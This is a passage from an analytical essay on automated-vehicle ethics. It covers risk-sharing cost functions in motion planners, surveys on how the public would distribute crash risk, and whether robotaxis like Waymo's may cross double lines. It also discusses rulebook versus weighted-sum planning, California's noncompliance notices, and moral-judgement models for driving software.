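Here $N$ is the number of other road users, $n$ counts the time steps in the plan, $\gamma_n$ weights risk by how far ahead it lies, and $w$ sets the importance of risk relative to the planner's other aims, such as following the intended route and speed, staying in lane and driving smoothly. In the cyclist example, the planner would choose path A under the egoistic cost, D under the altruistic cost and B under the collective cost. The collective cost has no term for equality or the worst off, so it resembles the Bayes principle with better information about what other people can foresee.

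Tolksdorf and colleagues ran the planner in 683 simulated scenarios: 547 at a T-junction, 71 with merging lanes and 65 based on recordings from a US highway. They also tried low, moderate and high levels of uncertainty among other road users about what the automated vehicle would do. The level of uncertainty made no difference to the egoistic planner, so each scenario needed seven runs, or 4,781 in all.

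In one T-junction scenario, the automated vehicle had to turn left with traffic coming from its left and from ahead. With the egoistic cost, it turned before another vehicle reached the junction, while with the collective or altruistic cost, it stopped and let that vehicle pass. In a merging scenario with the collective cost, the vehicle accelerated into a narrow gap when other drivers could predict its movements well, but slowed down and merged into a larger gap further back when they were less certain.

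Compared with egoistic planning, the collective cost raised the automated vehicle's own risk by 7.5 to 8.7 per cent and lowered the risk to every other road user by 8.4 to 22.3 per cent. The vehicle's average distance travelled fell by no more than about 1 per cent in any group of scenarios, and it sometimes travelled further.

Pure altruism did worst on overall risk. It put the automated vehicle in considerable danger without consistently making others much safer than the collective cost did. At the T-junction with high uncertainty, the altruistic vehicle travelled 11 per cent less distance than the egoistic one but was closer on average to the nearest road user, perhaps because it waited longer while others drove past.

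The percentages describe changes in estimated risk, not in crashes or injuries. Risk "from the other driver's perspective" depends partly on that driver's uncertainty, which does not by itself make a collision more likely if the automated car will leave enough room. The uncertainty can still cause harm, because the driver may swerve or brake, or be frightened even if nothing happens. The simulation could not show whether drivers would swerve or brake, because the other vehicles did not react to the automated one, and it did not measure fear. It therefore shows that the planner can reduce estimated risk, as it was built to do, but not how many people it would protect.

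The researchers also set the other road users' uncertainty by hand, at the same level for everyone in a scenario, because models that could estimate it are still at an early stage. A real car would have to estimate this uncertainty itself, and a cautious version could treat people as unaware of the car unless there was good evidence that they had seen it.

### How people would spread the risk

In *Autonomous vehicles and moral judgments under risk*, Krügel and Uhl (2022) asked whether automated vehicles should minimise the probability of an accident or balance probability against severity. They later surveyed a representative sample of 1,807 people in Germany on a version of this question. Participants saw an automated car driving between two other road users and moved it left or right to where they thought it should drive. A collision was very unlikely in any position and least likely in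 the middle. If one happened, everybody involved would die.

When one of the neighbouring cars carried more passengers than the other, people moved the automated car towards the one with fewer instead of keeping it in the middle. They accepted a somewhat higher chance of a crash to make the more deadly crash less likely. This choice fits the aim of minimising expected deaths better than it fits equality, since the middle position gives people on both sides the same chance of being hit. Geisslinger's participants also gave equality little weight, although their task was quite different.

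Participants who imagined themselves inside the automated car placed it in much the same position, even though the middle would have been safest for them. A simple misunderstanding does not explain this, because 92 per cent of people in a follow-up study knew that the middle had the lowest chance of a collision. But participants took no risk by moving a picture of a car, and real passengers might be less generous.

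*The global consensus on the risk management of autonomous driving* (Krügel and Uhl, 2025) extended the research to nearly 11,000 people in eight countries. Preferences were very similar across countries, and most participants again considered an accident's severity as well as its probability, instead of just minimising accidents. This makes a common international policy look more feasible, at least for choices this simple.

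Popular support does not resolve Goodall's objection about consent. Someone driving alone would get less room than a family in the next lane, and would bear extra risk just because they have no passengers. Adjusting for occupancy would also be hard in practice, because an automated car usually cannot tell how many people are in another vehicle unless the vehicles share that information.

In the German survey, participants gave a cyclist on one side of the automated car slightly more room than a car with one occupant on the other, but the difference could have been chance. They moved the automated car closer to the cyclist as the number of people in the other car grew. These results are limited evidence of how much room people want cars to leave cyclists, because a crash in the survey killed the people in the other car just as surely as it killed the cyclist. On a real road the cyclist would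 usually be hurt far more badly, so a survey with realistic injuries might find that people want cars to leave cyclists much more room.

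## When a vehicle may break a traffic rule

Giving a cyclist more room often means crossing the centre line, which is illegal on many roads. Human drivers do it anyway, and few people would praise a driver who squeezed past a cyclist just to stay in the lane. But a company that programs its cars to do the same has decided in advance to break the law, perhaps thousands of times a month, so it ought to have a good reason.

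Four reasons for breaking a traffic rule are easy to confuse. Two rules may conflict, so that a driver has to break one. Obeying a rule may defeat its purpose, as when a traffic light sticks on red and holds everyone up without protecting anyone. Breaking a rule may only save time, as when a driver rolls through a stop sign on an empty street. Or everyone else may be breaking the rule, as on a motorway where traffic flows at 10 km/h above the limit. A real conflict is the best excuse, because nobody can obey both rules. Saving time is a poor one, since most traffic rules slow somebody down.

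### Waymo and the stopped lorry

Bindley reports that Waymo's Chris Ludwick argues that the rule against crossing a double yellow line can conflict with the rule against obstructing traffic, and that a human driver stuck behind a stopped delivery lorry would cross the line to go around it. Waymo's cars now do the same.

The text of the law gives this argument little support. Section 21460 of the California Vehicle Code forbids driving to the left of double solid yellow lines, except for turns that the section permits. Section 22400 forbids blocking traffic but exempts a driver who stops to comply with the law. A car that waits behind the lorry therefore obeys both rules, and the lorry driver is the one obstructing traffic.

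Waymo would do better to argue that the no-passing rule does not serve its purpose when a car is getting around a parked lorry. According to the cycling advocacy group I Am Traffic, engineers began marking no-passing zones where drivers could not see far enough ahead to pass a vehicle travelling just below the speed limit. A car travelling at 80 km/h takes about 14 seconds to gain 40 metres on one travelling at 70 km/h, and it needs about 640 metres of clear road if another car is approaching at 80 km/h. A car that creeps around a parked lorry at 20 km/h might spend 25 metres in the other lane, and it needs about 90 metres of clear road if oncoming traffic is moving at 50 km/h. A car can therefore get around a parked lorry safely in many places where ordinary overtaking would be too dangerous.

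Waiting can also make the street more dangerous. Gerdes and Thornton (2016), in *Implementable Ethics for Autonomous Vehicles*, point out that a car waiting behind an obstacle makes the obstacle larger for the traffic behind it. An impatient driver then has to pass both and spend longer on the wrong side of the road.

This defence works only if the lorry will stay where it is and the car has a long enough view of the road ahead. If the lorry driver will be back in 20 seconds, crossing the line merely saves time, and if the lorry is standing just before a bend, crossing creates the danger the line is meant to prevent. Ludwick's remark about what a human would do adds little, because it only appeals to common practice.

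Lawmakers can also write exceptions into the traffic rules. A reader's comment under New Atlas' *Should autonomous vehicles be programmed to break the law?* quotes an Australian rule that lets drivers cross double lines to avoid an obstruction if they have a clear view of approaching traffic, crossing is necessary and reasonable, and they can do it safely. Under that rule, a car that meets these conditions when it passes the lorry does not break the law.

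### What drivers owe each other

Ford has a company policy of always following the law. Stanford engineer Chris Gerdes told Stanford HAI, the university's AI institute, that a project with Ford began with the questions of whether this policy applied to automated driving and when an automated vehicle could ethically break a traffic law. *Exceptional Driving Principles for Autonomous Vehicles* (D'Amato, Dancel and colleagues, 2022) presents the project's answer.

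The written traffic code is only part of the law. For example, it requires a "reasonable and prudent" following distance but gives no number. Court decisions and jury instructions fill some of these gaps, and D'Amato and colleagues argue that together with the code they form a social contract for driving. This contract centres on the duty of care that every driver owes to every other road user. A Texas court ruled that a driver commits no offence by leaving the lane when that is the prudent way to avoid a fallen branch or a cyclist who has strayed from a bike lane.

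Courts also recognise the defence of necessity, in which a defendant admits breaking the law but argues that there was no reasonable alternative. In a Californian case about reckless driving on the way to a hospital, the judge wrote that nobody has to "bleed to death at the altar of the Vehicle Code". Florida's version of the defence requires a real and imminent danger that the defendant did not intentionally cause, and the harm avoided must outweigh the harm done.

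D'Amato and colleagues turn this into an order of priorities:

- The vehicle must keep its duty of care to each road user, and may not breach its duty to one person to solve a problem with another.
- It may break the traffic code only to avoid or lessen an imminent collision, when no lawful manoeuvre would do and obeying would cause greater harm.
- Otherwise it must follow every explicit rule.
- Where a rule calls for judgement, it may choose whatever keeps traffic moving without unreasonable risk.

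To apply this, the planner draws three zones around the car. The outermost is for passenger comfort, the middle marks the distance that the duty of care requires, and the innermost marks a collision. The planner may consider an illegal path only if it predicts that someone will enter the innermost zone. The plan must also end with the car driving legally again or in a safe state. If a pedestrian steps out too close for the car to stop and the oncoming lane is empty, the car may swerve across a double yellow line. If another car is coming, the automated vehicle must stay in its lane and brake as hard as it can.

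In this scheme, custom can help show what "reasonable" means, but it cannot override an explicit rule, so a driver who speeds with the flow of traffic has no defence. A developer who thinks a rule is pointless has no defence for breaking it either, and the paper advises raising the matter with regulators.

Under the paper's approach, a car could treat a double-parked vehicle as an obstruction and go around it in a state whose code lets drivers cross the line to avoid "a hazard or obstruction". California's section appears to have no such exception, so Waymo's cars would have to wait there.

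Gerdes took a looser view in 2016, when he and Thornton observed that people weigh traffic laws against speed and convenience, and suggested that automated cars might need to do the same to fit in with traffic. They noted that Google had programmed its cars to exceed the speed limit when doing so increased safety. Evidence could support that safety claim, for example by showing that slower cars cause lane changes that are more dangerous than the extra speed. The later paper, which takes a stricter view, seems right to reject the claim that everyone speeds as a sufficient justification by itself.

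The later paper is less convincing when it treats legal and ethical duties as the same thing. Legislatures leave bad rules in place for years, and appeal courts rule on few traffic cases, with each ruling binding in only one state. The necessity defence also applies to what one person did in one emergency, whereas a developer decides in advance for a whole fleet and has had years to prepare. A jury might reasonably ask why the car was travelling so fast past a hidden kerb that it needed to swerve. D'Amato and colleagues accept that a car may lose the defence if it created the danger, but say that it should still avoid the injury.

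### The case for obeying anyway

One argument for strict obedience is that other people rely on the rules. An oncoming driver on a road with a double line does not expect to meet a car in their lane. But people also rely on habits. Gerdes and Thornton report that Google's early cars had trouble at four-way stops because they waited for other drivers to stop completely. Most drivers expect traffic to go around a parked lorry, and few expect an illegal U-turn, so the argument is stronger against the U-turn than against passing the lorry.

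Democratic authority is a stronger argument. D'Amato and colleagues point out that if automated vehicles obey the code, changing the code changes how they drive, which gives lawmakers more control than they have over human drivers. If each company chooses which laws to follow, the public may not know what it has chosen. Legislators may set speed limits expecting drivers to exceed them a little and police to overlook it, in which case a fleet that obeys perfectly faces a stricter law than they intended. But that is a better reason to revise the limit than to let a company guess what the legislature wanted.

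A fleet also repeats the same decision many times. If one in a hundred of the 1.5 million rides that Waymo gave in California in September 2026 met a stopped lorry on a road with a double line, and the car crossed the line each time, the fleet would make about 15,000 crossings in a month. A misjudgement that a careful human might make once in a lifetime would then happen regularly, and the company would earn money from the time saved. If the cars waited instead, they would hold up traffic about 15,000 times. A company can at least record every crossing and show the records to a regulator, which no human driver does.

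### Three ways to program a traffic rule

After deciding how much a rule should matter, an engineer has to encode that decision in the planner. The simplest way is to make the rule a hard constraint. Gerdes and Thornton simulated a car that meets an obstacle on a two-lane road with a shoulder. When both lane boundaries were hard constraints, the car stopped behind the obstacle and could not continue.

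They also made the boundaries soft, so that crossing one added a cost, and the car went around the obstacle on the side with the lower cost. Thornton tested such choices with a real vehicle on an obstructed two-lane road with a double yellow line. According to New Atlas, the car could stop, pass as close to the obstacle as possible to limit the violation, or leave it plenty of room. Thornton said that the close pass would be "very uncomfortable" for the person in the passenger seat. HeraldNet's *What are the 'ethics' of self-driving cars?* describes a similar test, with traffic cones standing in for a road crew, in which the car veered at the last moment and nearly hit the cones. Minimizing a cost function can naturally lead a car to cross the line only partway, which can be worse than either obeying the rule or crossing fully.

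A rulebook ranks the rules instead. Censi, Slutsky and colleagues (2019) introduced the idea in *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks* and used it on the automated cars of nuTonomy, where they worked. Each rule $r$ gives a plan $x$ a number $r(x)$ for how badly the plan violates it, with zero for full compliance. Plan $x$ is at least as good as plan $y$ if

$$\text{for every rule } r \text{ with } r(x) > r(y), \text{ there is a higher rule } r' \text{ with } r'(x) < r'(y).$$

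A plan may do worse on one rule only if it does better on a more important one. *Risk-Aware Rulebooks for Multi-Objective Trajectory Evaluation under Uncertainty* (2026) explains that two rules can also have equal rank or be incomparable, and gives the safety of property and the safety of animals as an incomparable pair. *Risk-Aware Optimal Control with Rulebooks* (2026) notes that a weighted sum is a special case in which all the rules have equal rank.

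Suppose a car catches up with a slow vehicle on a road with a double line, much like the cyclist case that Suryana and colleagues presented to their experts. The car could stay behind and be delayed by 60 seconds, or it could pass by crossing the line for 4 seconds, with a clear view and no oncoming traffic.

If a rulebook ranks lane-keeping above progress, the car follows, even if the delay is an hour, because passing would put it over the line for 4 seconds and following would keep it in its lane. A weighted sum might instead give a penalty of 10 for each second over the line and 1 for each second of delay. With an expected delay of 60 seconds, passing totals 40 and following totals 60, so the car passes. It would follow if the expected delay were under 40 seconds or if the penalty for crossing were above 15 per second.

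The table adds three other situations. Both rulebooks in it put avoiding collisions at the top.

| Treatment of the line | 60 s behind a slow vehicle | 30 s behind a slow vehicle | Lorry parked all day | Crossing is the only way to avoid a crash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard constraint | Follows | Follows | Waits | No permitted plan |
| Rulebook: lane-keeping above progress | Follows | Follows | Waits | Crosses |
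| Rulebook: blockage above lane-keeping | Follows | Follows | Passes | Crosses |
| Weighted sum, 10 against 1 | Passes | Follows | Passes | Crosses if a crash costs enough |

When a traffic rule is a hard constraint, nobody has to state how much delay is justified to avoid breaking it, although the people in the queue still have to wait. When no permitted plan exists, engineers commonly replace the constraint with a very large penalty, which means that other considerations can outweigh the rule.

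The weighted sum makes the trade-off explicit, but the method gives no basis for the 10. The result also depends on whose delay the engineer includes. In the 30-second case, a second car stuck behind the first brings the total delay to 60 seconds, and the vehicle crosses the line. D'Amato and colleagues put the usual planning horizon at about 10 seconds. A planner that counts only the delay within that horizon compares a crossing penalty of 40 with a delay of 10 and never passes. Some other part of the software has to estimate the full minute of delay, and that estimate can affect the decision as much as the weights do.

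A rulebook's ranking is easy to read, so the difficult choices tend to end up in its definitions. Censi and colleagues rank a rule against "blockage" above lane-keeping, which lets a car pass a stationary vehicle. Unless somebody refines the definition, the car will cross the line at once to pass a stopped lorry that will leave in 10 seconds, but will never cross it to pass a tractor moving at walking pace, because only the lorry counts as a blockage.

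The order of the lower rules matters too. Censi and colleagues had a car pass a stationary vehicle. It stayed in its lane and passed close by when lane-keeping ranked above clearance, but crossed the lane boundary when clearance ranked higher. Their production software had about 15 rules, and they estimated that covering all the traffic rules of Massachusetts or Singapore would take about 200. They argued that the most important priorities should come from regulation after public debate, not from engineers.

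### Testing and loosening the order

In *ScenicRules*, Chang, Beyazit and colleagues (2026) formalised 19 driving rules and sorted them into groups, because the rules could be ordered in more than $10^{35}$ ways. Across 92 scenarios, their ranking matched the majority's choice between pairs of driving paths about 81 per cent of the time. Adjusting the order of the groups for each scenario raised this to 85 or 86 per cent. A typical individual agreed with the majority only about 84 per cent of the time, so there was little room for improvement.

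This is good evidence that a fixed order can capture much of what people want. But the test left out progress and comfort because the data did not cover them, so it cannot show whether people would rather wait a minute than cross a double line. Much also depends on definitions. When the researchers counted a car as on the wrong side of the road only if its centre was over the line, instead of any part of it, the preferred path changed in 69 comparisons.

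Chang and colleagues also argue that the best order depends on context, since an ambulance on duty may need to put progress above the rules of the road. A 2025 survey, *Integrating Legal and Logical Specifications in Perception, Prediction, and Planning*, describes another way to handle context. Manas and Paschke attach layers of exceptions to a basic rule so software can tell a justified violation from an unjustified one. The Australian rule on obstructions would fit this structure well.

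*Real-Time Rulebook-Aware Nonlinear MPC for Autonomous Driving with Priority-Biased Tiered Slacks* (Hajieghrary, Walter and colleagues, 2026) replaces the strict order with weights. Its planner sorts rules into four tiers, which in order of priority are safety, traffic regulations, comfort and efficiency, and gives each tier a far larger weight than the one below. A big enough benefit in a lower tier can still outweigh a violation in a higher one. Raising the penalty for crossing from 10 to 1,000 in the worked example would have a similar effect. The car would pass only if it expected to lose more than 4,000 seconds, a little over an hour, which seems more sensible than waiting forever.

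Their method has the drawback of barely penalizing small violations, because the penalty grows with the square of the violation. In 150 simulated scenarios, the planner obeyed the safety and traffic rules about as well overall as the recorded human drivers, but its compliance with speed limits was 2.3 percentage points lower. Ten times a second, the planner records how far it departs from each rule. Someone investigating a crossing could see which rule it broke and by how much, which a single total would not show.

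### What California does about violations

Until July 2026, California police had nobody to cite when they saw a driverless car commit a moving violation. When officers in San Bruno stopped a Waymo for an illegal U-turn in September 2025, they could only talk to a Waymo operator through the car's speaker. The original version of a new state law, Assembly Bill 1777, would have allowed tickets, but ArcaMax reports that legislators weakened it.

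Under the rules that followed, an officer who sees an alleged violation may issue the manufacturer a "notice of autonomous vehicle noncompliance" (California Department of Motor Vehicles [DMV], *Notice of Autonomous Vehicle Noncompliance Reporting Requirements*, 2026). The notice carries no fine, but the company has to report the details of the incident (Wheelfront). The DMV then investigates and decides what the company must fix, and it can restrict, suspend or revoke the permit of a company that doesn't make the fixes (The Washington Times, 2026).

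The DMV does not appear to have published how many notices police have issued since July. It has used its power over permits, for example to ban Waymo's cars from freeways in November. Kelety (2026), in *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways*, reports that the department called the cars an "imminent hazard". The DMV could already suspend permits before July, so the ban is not evidence that the notices have changed how the cars drive.

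Parking is different, because a city can fine the owner of a parked car no matter who was driving. Gazetteer SF's *Waymo has been slapped with more than 8,300 parking tickets* (2026) counted 4,178 tickets in San Francisco in 2025 and 4,131 in 2026 by 19 July. The fines came to $957,008, or about $115 each, and some were for double parking and obstructing traffic (Electrek, 2026). Waymo's own cars are therefore sometimes the obstacle that other drivers may cross the line to pass. The company received 589 tickets in 2024, but its service has grown so much since then that the increase does not show that its cars have become more likely to park illegally.

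A $115 fine works much like a term in a cost function, since a company can decide that a convenient place to stop is worth the money. The threat of losing a permit is closer to a constraint, but a regulator is unlikely to revoke a permit because a vehicle crossed one double line. California's notices fall between the two. They carry no fine, and their effect depends on what the DMV does after receiving them.

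Arizona lets police ticket the company that owns a driverless car, but enforcement is still not simple. After Phoenix police stopped a Waymo, the dispatch record read "UNABLE TO ISSUE CITATION TO COMPUTER", and a police spokesperson had called ticketing the company "not feasible" (TechYes).

In California, an officer who sees a Waymo cross a double line to pass a lorry can now issue a notice. If the DMV decided that a careful crossing with a clear view needed no correction, it would in effect create an exception that the Vehicle Code lacks, but only for automated cars. The legislature could instead write the exception into the code, so that human drivers could use it too.

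## Models that combine several kinds of moral reason

A legislature that wrote such an exception would have to decide which reasons justify crossing the line. Preventing a crash surely would justify it, getting a passenger to work on time might not, and sparing a cyclist the stress of having a car close behind is somewhere in between. Several research groups argue that driving software must take account of all these kinds of reason, and they have built models to do so.

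### The case against a single theory

Most moral theories belong to one of three families. Consequentialists judge an action by its outcomes, and utilitarians, the best-known consequentialists, add up everyone's gains and losses. Deontologists judge an action by duties and rules, and virtue ethicists by the character it expresses. In the earlier case of the cyclist on a road with a double line, a utilitarian planner would pass if the benefits outweighed the risk, while a planner that treated traffic law as a strict duty would stay behind. A virtue ethicist would recommend driving as a considerate person would, but that advice gives an engineer little to program.

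Gros, Werkhoven and colleagues (2025), in *A methodology for ethical decision-making in automated vehicles*, argue that a framework based on a single theory cannot capture how people decide. *Toward Implementing the ADC Model of Moral Judgment in Autonomous Vehicles* (2020) similarly criticizes the earlier debate for mostly asking whether cars should be selfish or utilitarian. Cecchini and Dubljević, in *Moral Complexity in Traffic*, call for a framework that combines several ethical considerations and checks whether they are consistent.

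People seem to use several kinds of moral reason when they judge a driver, but this doesn't show that a good driving policy must do the same. In the Portland experiment, drivers passed black pedestrians more often than white ones, and software shouldn't copy that. Utilitarians can also give weight to rules without a second theory, because breaking rules has bad effects, such as making traffic less predictable. The practical argument for combining reasons is more persuasive. Philosophers still disagree about which moral theory is right, so a policy that people can accept from several standpoints is a safer choice for public roads than one based on a single theory. Such a policy still needs a way to combine the reasons when they conflict.

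### The Agent-Deed-Consequence model

Veljko Dubljević and Eric Racine introduced the Agent-Deed-Consequence (ADC) model in 2014 to describe how people form moral judgements. Dubljević and colleagues at North Carolina State University later extended it to traffic. *Morality on the road* (Pflanzer, Cecchini and colleagues, 2025) explains how the model's three inputs apply there. "Agent" covers the driver's character and intentions, "Deed" covers obedience to traffic rules, and "Consequences" covers the outcome. People are expected to find conduct acceptable if all three are positive, as with a careful ambulance driver whose patient recovers, and unacceptable if all three are negative. Mixed cases, such as a drug dealer who drives a bleeding child carefully to hospital but arrives too late, are harder to judge.

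The model predicts the direction of each influence but sets no weights. It also allows the inputs to interact, so breaking a rule might seem worse when the driver has bad intentions. The model therefore gives a planner little guidance in the cyclist case. If each input scores +1 or −1 and all count equally, passing considerately on an empty road scores +1 for the agent, −1 for the deed and +1 for the outcome. Staying behind scores +1, +1 and −1, because the passenger arrives late and the cyclist has a car close behind. Both options total +1. This scoring is also too coarse, because a minute's delay and a broken leg would both score −1 for the outcome.

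Pflanzer and colleagues ran what they describe as the first test of the model on everyday traffic. They analysed answers from 274 people with at least a master's degree in philosophy, each of whom read two short stories. In one, a caring or abusive parent is running late while driving a child to school. At a yellow light the parent either stops or speeds up, and the child either arrives on time or misses school because of a minor accident. In the other, a son who is kind or resentful towards a stray dog drives his disabled mother's cat to the vet. He obeys the traffic rules or ignores a stop sign, and he delivers the cat safely or causes an accident. Participants rated how acceptable the driver's conduct was on a scale from 1 to 10.

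All three inputs affected the ratings in the direction the model predicts. The researchers also expected utilitarians to give more weight to outcomes and deontologists to rules, but found no such difference. That could mean that people with different theories agree about everyday driving, which would help anyone writing a shared policy. It could also reflect how the researchers grouped participants. Participants rated how much intentions, rules and outcomes mattered to them, and a statistical method then divided them into three groups. The 159 people in the "virtue ethics" group rated the importance of outcomes at 5.93 out of 7 on average, compared with only 5.53 in the "utilitarian" group. The virtue group had the highest ratings for everything, so the groups differed partly in how readily people agreed with any statement. The deontology group had only 37 members.

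Cecchini, Pflanzer and colleagues (2026) tested the model again in *Goodness behind a wheel*, this time with video as well as text. Their first study compared written stories with computer-generated clips of the same scenes. They recruited 796 professional ethicists for it and kept 457 after removing incomplete, uniform or suspicious responses. The second study tested lay people, some of whom viewed immersive 360-degree scenes. The driver's character had a strong and consistent effect on judgements in both studies. Obeying the rules and avoiding a collision had less reliable effects, which varied with how the researchers presented the scene. The ethicists again largely agreed despite favouring different theories, though the researchers measured those preferences with the same questionnaire as before.

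These results are hard to apply to automated vehicles because character plays an important part in them. Cecchini and colleagues accept that a car has no character in the human sense, but suggest that its goals and how it brakes, accelerates and deals with others play a similar role. In the 2025 story, however, character meant whether a parent was abusive or caring towards a child, which has nothing to do with driving style. Nobody would want a robotaxi to decide whether to stop at a yellow light based on how its passenger treats their children, even if it could tell. If a polite driving style does count as good character, a company might also find that people excuse more rule-breaking by courteous cars.

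The stories also include the outcome, which isn't available when a planner has to choose. Two parents who speed up at the same yellow light take the same risk, even if only one of them has an accident. People may judge the parent who has the accident more harshly, but software can only respond to the odds. An engineer using the model would have to replace the actual outcome with an expected one, and these experiments did not test whether people's judgements would follow the same pattern.

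### Augmented Utilitarianism

Gros and colleagues think that the ADC model identifies the right broad components but doesn't specify what belongs in each. Their alternative, Augmented Utilitarianism, breaks moral judgement into a longer list of attributes and adds them up in an ethical goal function. In its simplest form the function is

$$U(x) = \sum_i w_i\, u_i\big(A_i(x)\big).$$

Here $x$ is a possible state of the world, such as the one that results from passing the cyclist. $A_i$ measures an attribute of that state, such as physical harm. $u_i$ converts the measurement into a utility, and $w_i$ is the attribute's weight. The vehicle should choose the action that leads to the highest total. The theory is "augmented" because the attributes can include whether an action was legal or who created the danger, which ordinary utilitarianism would count only through their effects.

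Society would choose the weights through representatives of the public, whom the researchers call experiencers. A legislature or other public body would appoint them to evaluate scenarios, and the function would change as their values changed. Gros and colleagues drew their first list of attributes from medical ethics, where doctors also have to weigh need, cost and fairness. They then asked 100 people aged 18 to 34, recruited on a campus, to rate each attribute's relevance from 1 to 5. The scenarios had everyday and life-or-death versions.

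| Attribute | Everyday scenes | Life-or-death scenes |
|---|---|---|
| Physical harm | 3.91 | 4.61 |
| Avoiding damage to the vehicle | 3.80 | 2.01 |
| Perceived vulnerability | 3.27 | 3.55 |
| Legality of the vehicle's action | 3.07 | 2.42 |
| A person's responsibility for the danger | 2.89 | 3.11 |
| Psychological harm | 2.81 | 3.69 |
| Giving everyone a chance at a full lifespan | 2.59 | 3.08 |
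| Arrival time | 2.37 | 1.99 |
| Choosing by lottery | 2.03 | 2.39 |
| Social status | 1.63 | 1.86 |

For everyday driving, participants rated damage to the vehicle almost as relevant as physical harm, and legality as more relevant than arrival time. Someone who knew only the research on trolley cases would not expect these ratings. About half of the participants thought the list of factors was incomplete, and their suggestions led the researchers to add environmental harm and energy efficiency.

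Four attributes differed clearly between the two kinds of scene: physical harm, psychological harm, legality and damage to the vehicle. Gros and colleagues suggest that the weights may therefore need to change when a situation becomes critical. But people may call harm more relevant in a life-or-death scene simply because there is more of it. A function with fixed weights already gives harm a larger share of the total when more harm is at stake. Changing the weights as well could count the danger twice, and someone would have to define when an ordinary overtaking manoeuvre becomes critical.

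A relevance rating is also different from a weight. Gros and colleagues were testing a way of finding attributes and did not turn the scores into a goal function. An engineer who tried to do so might use the everyday scores as weights and give each attribute a utility from 0 to 1. In the cyclist case, passing and following are equally safe, only following is legal, and only passing gets the passenger to work on time. Following gains 3.07 for legality and passing gains 2.37 for arrival time, so the car stays behind. The engineer might then add psychological harm to the cyclist, with a utility of 0.5 if the car follows and 0.8 if it passes. At a weight of 2.81, this gives passing an extra 0.84, enough to reverse the decision. If the 0.8 were 0.7, the car would still follow. The decision therefore depends on utilities that the study didn't measure, as well as on the weights.

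### Meaningful human control

A third approach starts from responsibility. As Suryana and colleagues recount, "meaningful human control" began as a demand about automated weapons, which critics feared could kill the wrong people and leave nobody responsible. In 2018 the philosophers Santoni de Sio and Van den Hoven turned the demand into a theory with two conditions. Investigators must be able to trace the system's behaviour to people who understand it and can answer for it, and the behaviour must respond to the reasons of the relevant people, which is called the tracking condition.

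In this sense, a reason is a consideration that justifies an action, which may differ from the motive behind it. A car tracks people's reasons if its behaviour changes when those reasons change. A car that always stays behind cyclists does the right thing on a double-line road, where passing is illegal. But it isn't tracking anyone's reasons, because it would also stay behind a cyclist who had stopped and waved it past on a road where passing was legal.

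Control in this sense does not require a hand on the wheel, so a driverless taxi could meet the condition, while a car with an inattentive supervisor could fail it. However, the condition doesn't establish whose reasons are relevant or which should take priority. To address the first question, Suryana and colleagues asked people who work on automated vehicles what should influence the vehicles' decisions. They contacted 35 experts and interviewed 18, 12 from universities and six from industry, nearly all working in the Netherlands, the United States and Britain. They sorted the answers into 13 categories.

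| Category of reason | Example from the interviews |
|---|---|
| Risk and safety | Leave extra room where something blocks the view |
| Regulatory compliance | Follow traffic law as a moral baseline |
| Social legitimacy | Drive courteously and never appear threatening |
| Fairness and equality | Give pedestrians the same consideration as people in cars |
| Efficiency | Avoid needless stops that disrupt traffic |
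| Comfort | Avoid harsh braking |
| Interaction with people | Slow down to show a pedestrian that the car is yielding |
| Cultural adaptation | Adapt to local yielding customs |
| User and public acceptance | Drive so that passengers feel no need to intervene |
| Environmental responsibility | Keep traffic smooth to reduce emissions |
| Continuous control | Keep monitoring the road in quiet stretches |
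| Vigilance and readiness | Do not rely on a driver staying alert for long periods |
| Handover of control | Warn the driver in good time |

Five of these categories (acceptance, the environment, continuous control, vigilance and handover) came from one expert each. So the list is useful for finding considerations an engineer might overlook, but it doesn't show how many people hold each view. Vigilance and handover matter mainly in vehicles with a supervising driver.

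A single reason can also support opposite actions. Two experts appealed to safety, but one would stay behind the cyclist because overtaking is risky, while the other would pass because a slow car disrupts traffic and creates its own risks. An engineer who adds "safety" to a list of reasons still has to work out which action it favours in each situation.

### The experts and the cyclist

Suryana and colleagues then showed the experts a video of the cyclist case, in which the passenger is due at a meeting. The oncoming lane is empty, but according to the written description, the passenger can see no safe passing zone. The researchers asked what the people in the scene would do next and why. They didn't directly ask what the car should do, but some experts volunteered an opinion.

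Experts who predicted that the car would stay behind the cyclist mostly mentioned the law and safety. They said its makers have programmed it to obey traffic rules and it would avoid a risky manoeuvre. Many of those who predicted overtaking expected the driver to do it rather than the software. Five described a driver who would lose patience or worry about the meeting, then take over and pass the cyclist. Another expert thought the car itself would pass, because British law allows drivers to cross the line to overtake a cyclist travelling below 10 miles per hour.

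The answers about what the car should do leaned the other way. The paper cites six experts who thought the car should pass the cyclist. They argued that staying behind would hold up traffic, frustrate the passenger, put stress on the cyclist and raise emissions. Only one said it should stay behind, arguing that makers should continue to program automated cars to follow the rules. That expert was the only one who specialised in the legal aspects of automated vehicles. With one legal specialist in the sample, it is unclear whether this view was professional or personal, but a panel with six might have produced a different majority.

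The predicted takeovers are an argument against strict obedience in cars with a supervising driver. If the driver will cross the line anyway, obedient software doesn't prevent the violation and leaves the manoeuvre to an impatient person who has just taken back the controls. The argument doesn't apply to driverless taxis, because nobody can take over and obedient software would keep the car in its lane.

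Suryana and colleagues derived an order of priorities from the interviews. Safety always comes first. The car should follow the law by default, but may depart from it in a limited way when it conflicts with more important values. If strict compliance would hinder comfort, efficiency or environmental quality, the car should take the pragmatic option, as long as it stays fully safe.

This is much more permissive than the Ford and Stanford approach, which allows a violation only to avoid or lessen an imminent collision. Almost every traffic rule makes somebody less comfortable or slows them down, so the safety condition is nearly the only limit on which violations are allowed. Taken literally, "fully safe" would rule out any use of the oncoming lane, because there is always some chance that a car will appear, but a looser reading would allow whatever the company considers safe enough. The experts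 also had no measured risk to judge, so each had to decide whether to believe the empty lane, which suggested that passing was safe, or the written description, which suggested the opposite.

### A supervisor that monitors three scores

The companion paper *A Framework for Ethical Decision-Making in Automated Vehicles through Human Reasons-based Supervision*, by the same team, implements the tracking condition in software. A supervising program scores the car's driving from the standpoint of a policymaker, a cyclist and a driver. Each score should run from 0 (completely dissatisfied) to 1 (fully satisfied). If any score falls below 0.7, the program signals the planner to look for a new path.

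The policymaker's score is 1 while the car is on its own side of the road. Once the car is $y$ metres over the centre line, the score falls to $e^{-0.2y}$. The driver's score is 1 until the car has spent a total of 10 seconds within 12 metres of the cyclist, and then becomes

$$R_{driver} = e^{-0.2(t-10)},$$

where $t$ is the time spent that close. Setting this equal to 0.7 gives

$$t = 10 + \frac{\ln(1/0.7)}{0.2} \approx 11.8 \text{ seconds}.$$

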